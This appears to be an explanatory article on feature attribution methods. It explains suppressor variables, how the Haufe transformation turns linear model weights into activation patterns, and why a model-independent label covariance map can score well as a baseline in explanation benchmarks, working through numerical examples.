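# Model-independent covariance baselines for feature attribution: why an explanation that ignores the trained model can still score well

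## Feature attribution, suppressor variables and benchmarks with known answers

Feature attribution is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. A feature attribution method gives each input of a model (each *feature*) an importance score. The features may be the entries on a loan form, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The resulting list of scores is an *explanation map*. For images, people usually draw it as a heat map over the picture.

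Lending is a convenient everyday case. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, used it when they asked legal experts to judge explanations of an automated decision. Take an invented lender whose model computes

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{income} - 6 \times \text{missed payments},$$

with income in thousands of euros a year, and who lends at a score of 10 or more. An applicant who earns 40 and has missed two payments gets 16 − 12 = 4, and no loan.

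This is a linear model, which in general computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$. A weight is the amount by which the output changes when one feature goes up by one unit and the others stay fixed. The weights of a linear model are therefore its gradient, the slope of the output along each input. Many attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient. One reason not to read the weights directly as importances is that they depend on the units of the features. If the lender recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the weight would drop from 0.4 to 0.0004 and every decision would stay the same.

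The applicant wants to know about one decision, so they need a map for a single input, called a *local* explanation. For a linear model, each feature's contribution is its value times its weight, minus the same product for the average applicant. As Molnar points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, these contributions are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total fairly among contributors. If the average applicant earns 35 and has missed half a payment, for a score of 11, then income contributes +2 and missed payments contribute −9. These add up to −7, the full difference between the applicant's score of 4 and the average applicant's 11.

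An auditor would rather have a *global* map, which describes the model across all applicants. One way to get it is to average the absolute values of many single-input maps. Absolute values are necessary because the signed contributions in this example cancel to exactly zero over the whole population. For a linear model, the weights themselves can also serve as the global map.

### Covariance, correlation and independence

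Weights belong to the model. How a feature relates to the *label*, the outcome that the model has to predict, is a matter of the data, and statistics has standard measures for it. The covariance of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E\big[(X - E[X])\,(Y - E[Y])\big],$$

where $E$ stands for the average. It is positive if $X$ tends to lie above its own average when $Y$ does, and negative if the two tend to move in opposite directions. When the label takes the values −1 and +1 equally often, the formula reduces to something simpler: half the difference between the feature's average in one class and its average in the other.

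Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $\mathrm{Corr}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/(\mathrm{Std}(X)\,\mathrm{Std}(Y))$. The division removes the units and leaves a number between −1 and 1.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. $X$ and $Y$ are statistically independent if $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y)$ for every pair of values, so learning $X$ does not change the probabilities of $Y$. Independent variables always have zero covariance, but the converse is false. For example, if $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Y = X^2$, their covariance is zero even though $X$ determines $Y$.

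### Suppressor variables

A feature can be independent of the label and still belong in the best possible model. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this with two channels of a brain recording. One channel picks up the signal of interest together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up the disturbance only:

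$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Let the label $y$ be the signal $s$, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let $d$ be independent of $s$. The task is to recover $y$ from the two readings.

Suppose $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2. A classifier (a model that outputs a category) that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is right about 69% of the time. One that uses only $x_2$ is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A classifier that uses both can always be right, because $x_1 - x_2 = s = y$. The best linear classifier therefore has weights $(1, -1)$. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but the covariance with the label is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

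Features like $x_2$, called *suppressor variables*, are independent of the label but improve prediction by cancelling noise in other features. They can do this because a feature that is independent of the label on its own can depend on it once another feature is known. For example, $x_1 = 2$ could result from a label of +1 and a disturbance of 1, or from a label of −1 and a disturbance of 3, and the value of $x_2$ distinguishes the two cases.

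A suppressor's weight can also be positive and large. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two features have correlated noise and only $x_1$ differs between the classes. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$ in the sample. The optimal classifier nevertheless gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$, so ranking the features by weight would put the uninformative one first.

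Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A physiological marker rises with a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. If the normal level is 20 in women and 30 in men, and the disease adds 10, a reading of 30 means either an ill woman or a healthy man. A model that also has the patient's sex can subtract the right normal level and diagnose better, so sex gets a substantial weight. A clinician who sees sex high on the explanation map may conclude that it is linked to the disease, or even causes it. A clinician who knows that sex is not linked to the disease may stop trusting a good model.

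Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, suggest that background pixels in photographs can also act as suppressors, because they carry information about the lighting that a model can use to correct the pixels of the object. The background lighting has no statistical association with the label. This distinguishes it from a better-known example, a watermark that happens to appear mostly on pictures of one class, which is a confounder and is associated with the label.

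Attribution methods do not generally separate these cases. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for what popular methods return on a two-feature problem of this kind. When the noise in the two features is correlated, the gradient, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input), SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path) all give the suppressor non-zero importance. Several methods that use the covariances in the training data give it exactly zero.

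The classifier in the two-channel example does depend on $x_2$, since changing $x_2$ changes its output. Haufe and colleagues argued that whether the non-zero score for $x_2$ is a mistake depends on the purpose of the analysis. A brain-computer interface that decodes a paralysed patient's intentions needs weights that cancel the disturbance, but a surgeon who used the same weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

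### Data with known answers

The map in the two-channel example is easy to read correctly because whoever invented the example knows where the signal went. Real datasets, such as a hospital's records, come with labels for the patients but no list of the features that carry information about those labels. Comparing attribution methods with one another does not identify those features either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

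A common substitute for a known answer is to remove a feature and see how the model's output changes. The removed feature has to be replaced with some value, and Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) warn in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that this value can produce artefacts or an input unlike anything in the training data. They also cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, which suggests that the field has not settled on how to evaluate explanations. Another option is to ask people to mark the important features, but they mark the ones they expect to matter.

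Synthetic data avoid this problem because the researcher writes the rule that generates them, and so knows which features carry the label. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues made images of 8 × 8 pixels by adding together a fixed signal pattern multiplied by the label, a disturbance pattern of random strength, and noise. By construction, the informative pixels are those where the signal pattern is not zero. The signal pattern lies entirely in the left half of the image, so any importance assigned to the right half is a false positive. The data can also be partly natural. One can take an ordinary sentence containing "she" and "her", make a second copy with "he" and "his", and train a model to tell the two versions apart, which it can do only from the altered words.

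In a benchmark, the *ground truth* is the set of features that count as correct to highlight. To evaluate an attribution method, a researcher trains a model on the data, runs the method on the model, and measures how well the resulting map matches the ground truth.

In both examples, the ground truth comes from the rule that generated the images or sentences, before any model exists. A trained model may use only some of the informative features, or rely on other features. *XAI-Units (2025)*, a collection of tests for attribution methods, warns that a ground truth derived from synthetic data may not match the imperfect model that training produces. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead define the ground truth by the model's behaviour. They change one part of a synthetic input, where parts can be removed cleanly, and record how much the output changes.

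### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature uses the word "baseline" for two unrelated things, sometimes within one paper.

Often it means a *reference input*, the point from which a method measures contributions. The loan example had one in the average applicant. Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, makes the comparison explicit. It moves in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradient on the way:

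$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The baseline $x'$ might be an all-black picture for images or a vector of zeros for text. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula reduces to $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, the calculation from the loan example.

The choice of reference input can change whether a feature counts for or against an applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses a method that finds the principal reasons for a credit denial by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. If the approved profile has an income of 45 and no missed payments, for a score of 18, the declined applicant's contributions become −2 for income and −12 for missed payments. Income counted in this person's favour when the reference was the average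 applicant, but it is now a reason for refusal, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

The other meaning of "baseline" is the ordinary one in experimental science, a simple competitor that a serious method ought to beat. Here the baseline is itself an explanation map, benchmarked alongside the maps from attribution methods. Clark and colleagues use both kinds of baseline in one experiment. They set the reference input to zero for the methods that need one, and they also score four maps that involve no model: two edge-detection filters, random numbers, and the input image itself with its negative values removed. From here on, "baseline" means a comparison map of this kind, and "reference input" refers to the first meaning.

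A baseline that ignores the trained model can still score well by using the data, although random baselines usually score worse than attribution methods. The *label covariance map* assigns each feature its covariance with the label, so computing it requires only a table of labelled examples. The map is global, meaning it is identical for every input, and it does not depend on any model. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) compared it with eight established attribution methods on a benchmark of gendered sentences, and it scored higher than all eight.

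## From model weights to covariance: how the pattern is derived

The label covariance map came from an attempt to make the weights of linear models interpretable. Neuroscientists train classifiers to tell from a brain recording which of two tasks a person was doing, and many of them then treated the channels with the largest weights as the places where the brain does the task. Haufe and colleagues showed why this is unsafe and proposed a formula that converts the weights into an *activation pattern*, the covariance of each channel with the model's output. For one common family of models, replacing the output with the label leaves the result unchanged, so the formula no longer needs a model.

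### Forward and backward models

A *forward model* describes how the data came about. Some hidden quantities $s$ (a brain process, a heartbeat) reach the measured channels with certain strengths, and noise comes on top:

$$x = A s + \varepsilon.$$

Each column of the matrix $A$ is the activation pattern of one hidden quantity. It gives the strength and sign with which that quantity appears in each channel. In the two-channel example, where $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, the signal $s$ has the pattern (1, 0) and the disturbance $d$ has the pattern (1, 1).

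A *backward model* runs from the data to an estimate of the hidden quantities:

$$\hat s = W^\top x.$$

Classifiers and regression models are backward models. Haufe and colleagues call the columns of $W$ filters, since each one must amplify a signal and suppress everything else. We cannot tell from a channel's single weight how much of it serves to amplify the signal and how much to suppress the rest.

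In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) observed that the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights. In the two-channel example, if the disturbance reaches the second channel at double strength, so that $x_2 = 2d$, the filter that recovers $s$ changes from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5), although the signal is unchanged. If half of the signal instead leaks into the second channel, so that $x_2 = 0.5s + d$, the filter becomes (2, −2), which points in the same direction as the original even though the second channel now carries signal.

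To get from a filter to a pattern, Haufe and colleagues look for a forward model that fits the estimates $\hat s$. They impose one condition: the noise $\varepsilon$ must be uncorrelated with $\hat s$, so that $A\hat s$ captures everything in the data that varies linearly with the estimates. Their Theorem 1 states that exactly one forward model meets this condition, and that its patterns are

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

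Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features, a table with the covariance of every pair, and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the estimates.

With a single output the proof is short. Write $x = a\hat s + \varepsilon$ and take the covariance with $\hat s$ on both sides. The noise term vanishes, which leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Because $\hat s = w^\top x$, the left side equals $\Sigma_x w$, and therefore

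$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

The division rescales all entries equally, so the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, which is enough for comparing features. An entry $a_j$ is the amount by which feature $j$ rises, on average, when the output rises by one unit, whereas the weight $w_j$ is the amount by which the output changes when feature $j$ alone rises by one unit. The pattern and the weights are proportional if all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but brain recordings hardly ever meet these conditions.

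Neuroimaging researchers now call this conversion the Haufe transformation, and it can reverse a conclusion. *Predicting brain volumes from anthropometric and demographic features* reports weights and transformed values for models that predict the volume inside the skull from body measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Waist circumference has a weight of −14.47 and a transformed value of 0.45. Both can be right. Among people who are alike in sex, body weight and the other measurements, the model predicts a smaller volume for those with wider waists, but people with wider waists in general have larger skulls. Within each sex the transformed value is close to zero (−0.04 for women, 0.07 for men), so most of the 0.45 probably reflects men's tendency to have wider waists and larger heads. An activation pattern contains every association between a feature and the output, including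 those that run through a third variable.

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out what researchers can conclude from such associations. If the experimenter assigns stimuli at random, a feature that depends on the stimulus must be an effect of it. If the recording precedes a response such as a movement, a feature that depends on the response is only a possible cause, since something unobserved could drive both. Suppressor variables improve a backward model but are irrelevant in the forward one. Weichwald and colleagues say these variables provide context for the other features and do not call them confounds. These rules rely on statistical independence, which zero covariance guarantees only if the variables are jointly normal.

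### How the model drops out

Least-squares regression picks the weights that minimise the average squared difference between output and label. When features and label have mean zero, those weights are $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$. Inserting them into the formula for the pattern gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \Sigma_x \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

The correlations between features enter the weights through $\Sigma_x^{-1}$, and multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ removes them. This leaves the label covariance map, which anyone with the data could have computed before training. Haufe and colleagues conclude that least-squares regression improves the prediction, but its activation pattern adds nothing to what a channel-by-channel comparison with the label already reveals.

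A slightly more general version shows how far the result reaches. For any model with output $\hat y$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) - \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y - \hat y).$$

The covariance with the output therefore equals the covariance with the label whenever the model's errors are uncorrelated with every feature. Least squares makes them uncorrelated on the training data, so the two covariances are exactly equal there, even when there are more features than examples and $\Sigma_x$ has no inverse. They are also equal, up to a common factor, for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that is optimal for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix. If a nonlinear model such as a neural network outputs the true average of $y$ for every input $x$, its errors are also uncorrelated with every feature, and the covariance of its output with the features is again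 the label covariance map. Two such models could compute their outputs in completely different ways and still have the same activation pattern.

Elsewhere the identity is approximate. On new data, the errors of a least-squares model are only roughly uncorrelated with the features. Logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, satisfies the identity on its training data for the probability (if it has an intercept and no penalty on its weights), and only approximately for the score. Ridge regression penalises large weights by an amount $\lambda$, and its pattern is

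$$\Sigma_x w = \Sigma_x(\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

When $\lambda = 0$, the pattern is the label covariance map. As $\lambda$ grows, the pattern approaches a multiple of $\Sigma_x\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, which Haufe and colleagues describe as the class difference "smoothed" by the covariance of the data. This smoothing spreads importance from informative features to any feature that correlates with them.

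### The two-feature example in numbers

The second example from Haufe and colleagues, in which the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one, is small enough to work through in full. The two classes have labels +1 and −1 and are equally frequent. Their means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only $x_1$ differs between them. Within each class the features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix

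$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The optimal weights are $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference of the class means. The determinant of $\Sigma$ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

$$w \propto \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.14 \\ 14.29 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

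Within a class, $x_2$ tends to be low when the noise in $x_1$ is high, so adding $2x_2$ cancels much of that noise. Accuracy rises from about 93% with $x_1$ alone to about 99%.

For the pattern one needs the covariance matrix of all the data together. The distance between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of $x_1$ and changes nothing else:

$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_x\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 - 0.60 \\ -0.30 + 0.30 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

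The activation pattern is proportional to (1, 0), so the suppressor's entry is zero. The label covariance map, half the difference between the class means, is (1.5, 0). It is also proportional to (1, 0), as the identity requires.

### When the model is not optimal

Now take a model that does not use $x_2$ at all. Its weights are (1, 0) and its output is simply $x_1$. At 93% correct it is a respectable classifier, and its activation pattern is

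$$\Sigma_x\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 \\ -0.30 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry for $x_2$ is no longer zero, because the output still contains the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlates with that noise. So the pattern marks a feature that the model ignores and that is independent of the label. This is not useful to someone auditing the model or to a scientist studying the data. The label covariance map is still (1.5, 0), because the data have not changed.

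The −0.30 looks small next to 3.27 mainly because $x_2$ varies little. The correlation between $x_2$ and the output is −0.43. The effect is easy to see in the two-channel example, where a model that uses only $x_1$ and is right 69% of the time has a pattern proportional to (5, 4), while the covariance with the label is (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that noise left over in the output makes noise channels appear in the pattern. They suggest checking the model's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. That check would catch the 69% model but might miss the 93% one, since many practitioners would be happy with that accuracy.

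An ordinary penalty on the weights produces this case. In this example, ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives weights proportional to (1, 1.2) and a pattern proportional to (2.91, −0.12). With a very large $\lambda$, the weights approach the direction (1, 0), which is the model that ignores $x_2$. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* explains the Haufe transformation with two brain connections that together predict a behaviour perfectly, one of them pure noise, and notes that the transformation brings the noise connection close to zero. The study uses kernel ridge regression on a 400 × 400 table of connections. A penalised model of noisy behaviour does not predict perfectly, so the transformation cannot guarantee that a noise connection ends up close to zero.

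The same caution applies to the causal rules. According to Weichwald and colleagues, if a feature in an experiment with random stimuli depends on the stimulus but does not help a decoder that has all the other features, it is an indirect effect of the stimulus. Using the pattern (3.27, −0.30) and the weights (1, 0) as evidence would lead someone to classify $x_2$ as an indirect effect, although the stimulus has no effect on it. The pattern of a suboptimal model describes which features vary with the model's output. Finding out whether a feature varies with the stimulus requires comparing it with the stimulus itself.

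### Covariance, correlation, class means and FIRM

Several measures in the literature are similar to the label covariance map, and papers sometimes call one by another's name. The measures differ in whether they compare a feature with the label or with the model's output, and in whether they divide by the feature's standard deviation.

The difference of class means is proportional to the label covariance map. For two classes coded −1 and +1, with a share $p$ of the examples in the positive class, the covariance equals $2p(1-p)$ times the difference of the means. This factor is the same for every feature, so unequal class sizes do not change the relative importances.

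Correlation divides by the standard deviation, so it is sensitive to noise in a way that covariance is not. In the two-channel example, the disturbance leaves the covariance of $x_1$ with the label at 1 but lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.45. When Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels, the correlation map lost most of the signal in a corner where a strong disturbance overlapped it, while the covariance map kept it. But if an artefact with a huge amplitude, such as an eye blink in a brain recording, happens to be slightly related to the task, its covariance with the label can exceed that of a weak but reliable neural signal. Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at correlations in that situation.

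The *Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, or FIRM, applies to any model with a numerical output. Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, define it in two steps. First they compute the average output among all inputs in which feature $j$ has the value $t$:

$$q_j(t) = E[f(x) \mid x_j = t].$$

The feature's importance is then the standard deviation of $q_j(x_j)$ over the data, so a feature is unimportant if the average output hardly changes with $t$. For a linear model and normally distributed features, the importance is the absolute value of entry $j$ of $\Sigma_x w$ divided by the standard deviation of feature $j$, which is a rescaled activation pattern. If the model is fitted by least squares, the importance is the absolute value of the feature's correlation with the label, times a constant.

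The table below compares the measures on the two-feature example. Its last column shows what happens to a feature's score when its values are multiplied by a positive number $c$ and the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same.

| Measure for feature $j$ | Optimal model, weights (1, 2) | Model that ignores $x_2$, weights (1, 0) | Score after multiplying the feature by $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
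| Weight | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | divided by $c$ |
| Covariance with the output | (2.67, 0) | (3.27, −0.30) | multiplied by $c$ |
| FIRM | (about 1.5, 0) | (1.81, 0.77) | unchanged |
| Covariance with the label | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | multiplied by $c$ |
| Difference of class means | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | multiplied by $c$ |
| Correlation with the label | (0.83, 0) | (0.83, 0) | unchanged |

In the loan example, changing the unit of income from thousands of euros to euros divided its weight by 1,000, but it multiplies the covariance of income with the label by 1,000. A covariance map is therefore easiest to defend when all features share a unit, as pixels do. For a loan form, one would first standardise the columns, which turns the covariance map into a correlation map. Some researchers use correlations but keep the original method's name. For example, *Exploring the link between body physiology and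 cognition* computes correlations with the model's predictions and calls this the Haufe transformation.

An experiment by Zien and colleagues shows why it can be useful to assign importance to features the model does not use. They generated random DNA sequences and planted the string GATTACA in half of them, usually with one letter altered. The intact string was too rare to be a reliable clue, so a classifier trained on 5,000 sequences relied on shorter fragments of it, and the full string's weight was erratic. FIRM still clearly identified GATTACA, because the full string correlates with the fragments. The same mechanism gives $x_2$ a score of 0.77 for the model that ignores it. Whether this effect helps or misleads depends on whether the correlated feature is related to the label.

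Zien and colleagues also anticipated replacing model outputs with training labels. They note that FIRM then works "without a prior learning step" and that the results will usually be similar. In a small test with a logical formula of two variables, however, the scores from a trained classifier differed from those from the true labels. Zien and colleagues took the difference as a sign that FIRM helps people to understand the learner rather than the problem.

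### Computing the label covariance map

The computation takes a single pass through the labelled examples.

1. Write each example as a row of numbers in which a given column always stands for the same thing, such as the pixel in one position or one word of the vocabulary. For the gendered sentences of GECOBench, Wilming and colleagues used tf-idf values, which count how often a word occurs in a sentence and give more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection.
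2. Code the label as a number, for example −1 and +1. With three or more classes that have no natural order, make one map per class and compare that class with the rest. Numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 would invent an order.
3. Subtract the average from every column and from the label.
4. For each column, multiply the centred feature by the centred label in every row and average the products:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{ij} - \bar x_j)(y_i - \bar y).$$

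5. Put the scores back on the input. For images, the vector $c$ is itself an image. In a sentence, each word receives the score of its column.
6. Take absolute values if only the size of the importance counts, and divide by their sum if the benchmark expects scores that add up to one.

An uninformative feature gets a score close to zero, but rarely exactly zero. The random error is roughly the feature's standard deviation times the label's, divided by the square root of the number of examples. For $x_2$ in the two-feature example, this is about 0.04 with 100 examples and 0.004 with 10,000. Identifying the informative features from their scores therefore requires a threshold or a statistical test.

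The numbers chosen in the first step also affect the ranking. Suppose each column records only whether a word is present, "she" occurs in 60% of the female sentences and "aunt" in 1%, and neither occurs in the male ones. The covariances are 0.30 and 0.005, although every sentence containing either word is female. The correlations, 0.65 and 0.07, differ by a smaller factor. Tf-idf also narrows the gap because it gives rare words larger values.

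### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

The covariance between a feature and the output can be computed for any model, however complex. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* computes it between points in a brain scan and predictions that build on a deep network. The calculation needs nothing from the network except its outputs. This approach treats the network as a single step, whereas Kindermans and colleagues applied the idea to every neuron.

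A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is a small backward model and has a pattern of its own. With $x$ now standing for the neuron's inputs, and $y$ for its weighted sum instead of the label, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Many neurons then pass the sum through a rectifier, which replaces negative values by zero. Such a neuron has to cancel disturbances only for inputs on which its sum is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for those inputs:

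$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top E_+[xy] - w^\top E_+[x]\,E[y]}.$$

Here $E_+$ is the average over inputs with a positive sum, and $E$ is the average over all inputs. The denominator only sets the scale.

The ordinary gradient explains a prediction by working back from the network's output to its input, multiplying by the weights at each layer. *PatternNet* multiplies by the patterns $a_+$ instead and estimates the signal in the input that the network responded to. *PatternAttribution* multiplies by the products of weights and patterns, $w_j a_{+,j}$, and returns how much each part of the input contributed to the output. PatternNet and PatternAttribution both require the network's weights and the activity of its neurons on many inputs. The label covariance map requires neither, but it needs labels, which the other two methods do not use once the network is trained. A later method,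 PatternLocal, makes a similar correction in the neighbourhood of one input.

For a single linear neuron, PatternNet reduces to the activation pattern, so it has the same problem with a model that ignores $x_2$. PatternAttribution avoids this because it multiplies the pattern by the weights, and the weight of $x_2$ is zero. But this works only for features with a weight of exactly zero. A model with weights (1, 1), which uses the suppressor too little, gets contributions of 1.05 and −0.05.

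Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how much of the neuron's output a linear formula could still recover from the remainder. In the higher layers, the weights estimated the signal hardly better than random directions did, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information. In a second test, they replaced image patches of 9 × 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the most important ones. The classifier's confidence fell fastest with the maps from PatternAttribution. Maps based on the plain covariance pattern, which makes no allowance for rectifiers, did poorly. So in a deep network, applying the covariance formula neuron by neuron is not enough to produce a useful map.

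### How often weights mislead in practice

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. They took a recording from electrodes inside the skull of an epilepsy patient at rest, divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, so that the noise was real but the signal was known. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the spread of the background activity, and the number of channels carrying it from 2 to all 38.

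They then trained two linear classifiers and compared the weights with the signal they had added. For a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, the average similarity was 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 for whole channels, where 1 means perfect agreement in direction. A classifier that favours solutions with few channels scored 0.58 and 0.72. Channels without signal received notable weight only when the signal was weak, and they seldom ranked in the top ten. Testing each channel on its own also produced errors. At signal strengths above 4, it flagged channels to which the researchers had added nothing, which can also happen with a label covariance map.

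These results make it plausible that many published weight maps highlight roughly the right places, but they do not show that weights can be interpreted reliably when the signal is strong. In the two-feature example, the optimal weights are proportional to the difference between the class means, so moving the classes ten times farther apart multiplies both weights by ten and leaves their ratio at 1 to 2.

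Regularisation probably explains part of the good agreement. The classifiers had 38,038 features and 116 trials, and a support vector machine penalises large weights. In ridge regression, the weights approach the direction of $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$ as the penalty $\lambda$ grows. A strongly penalised model can thus have weights that resemble the label covariance map while its activation pattern diverges from it. Researchers cannot rely on this, because they normally choose the penalty to improve prediction.

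Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are trustworthy in some cases but admit that it is hard to know which case applies to a real dataset. They also did not vary the correlations between channels, which came from a single patient. Those correlations determine how far an optimal model's weights depart from its pattern.

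## What random maps, image filters and covariance maps each test as baselines

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial map would score. Many benchmarks report *mass accuracy*, the share of total importance that falls on the ground truth. For the GECOBench sentence "She touches the heart of her Aunt", a map of random numbers scores 3/7, or 43%, on average if the three gendered words are the ground truth, and 2/7, or 29%, if only the two words about the subject count. A method that scores 0.43 on the first task and 0.29 on the second therefore does no better than random on either, even though its score is higher on the first.

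A map of random numbers is the weakest baseline. Image filters and the label covariance map can score much higher, and what we can conclude from comparing an attribution method with either one depends on the information that baseline uses.

### What each baseline uses

Every baseline lacks at least the trained weights that an attribution method works on.

| Map | Trained model | Single input | Labels |
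|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | no | no |
| Sobel or Laplace edge filter | no | yes | no |
| The input used as its own map | no | yes | no |
| Attribution method on an untrained network | architecture only | yes | no |
| Label covariance map | no | no | yes, with the training data |
| Attribution method on the trained network | yes | yes | mostly through the model |

In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) used an untrained network with random weights as a baseline. They ran the usual attribution methods on it and compared the resulting maps with those from trained networks.

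A baseline can serve two purposes. A *null baseline* lacks the information under test, so its score shows what is possible without that information. A *reference baseline* suits the data, and its score shows what is attainable. Wilming and colleagues use random noise as a null baseline for the hypothesis that a map contains no information about the gendered words. This hypothesis is easy to reject. A more demanding null baseline has everything the method has except the one thing being tested. The untrained network comes close because it lacks only what training added.

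The next table lists what follows when a method scores higher than a baseline, about the same, or lower.

| Baseline | Method scores higher | About the same | Method scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The map contains some information about the ground truth, from whatever source | The score is no evidence of such information | The map favours features outside the ground truth |
| Edge filter, or the input itself | Something besides contrast or brightness contributes | Contrast or brightness alone could produce the score | Visible structure locates the ground truth better than the method does |
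| Untrained network | Training contributes | Architecture and input could produce the score | Training moved importance away from the ground truth |
| Label covariance map | The model, the single input or both contribute | The data alone could produce the score | The data alone could produce more than this score; on linear data, the method also falls short of what is attainable |

The middle column uses "could" because two maps may reach the same score in different ways. If they tie, the score is not evidence for the claim, but the claim may still be true.

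A good method can also score below these baselines. In the two-feature example, the optimal model has weights (1, 2) and only $x_1$ is informative. A map of these weights describes the model exactly but has a mass accuracy of 1/3, while random noise gets 1/2 on average and the label covariance map gets 1.

### Losing to random numbers

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used random rankings and a Sobel filter as controls, which they called a lower bound that every method should beat. Their test ranks each picture's pixels by importance, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered pictures. A better map should make the new network lose more accuracy.

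Retraining greatly changes the measured effect of removing pixels. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the accuracy of a network trained on intact ImageNet photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the altered photographs still reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs. Photographs contain so much redundant information that a network trained on a tenth of the pixels retains most of the accuracy.

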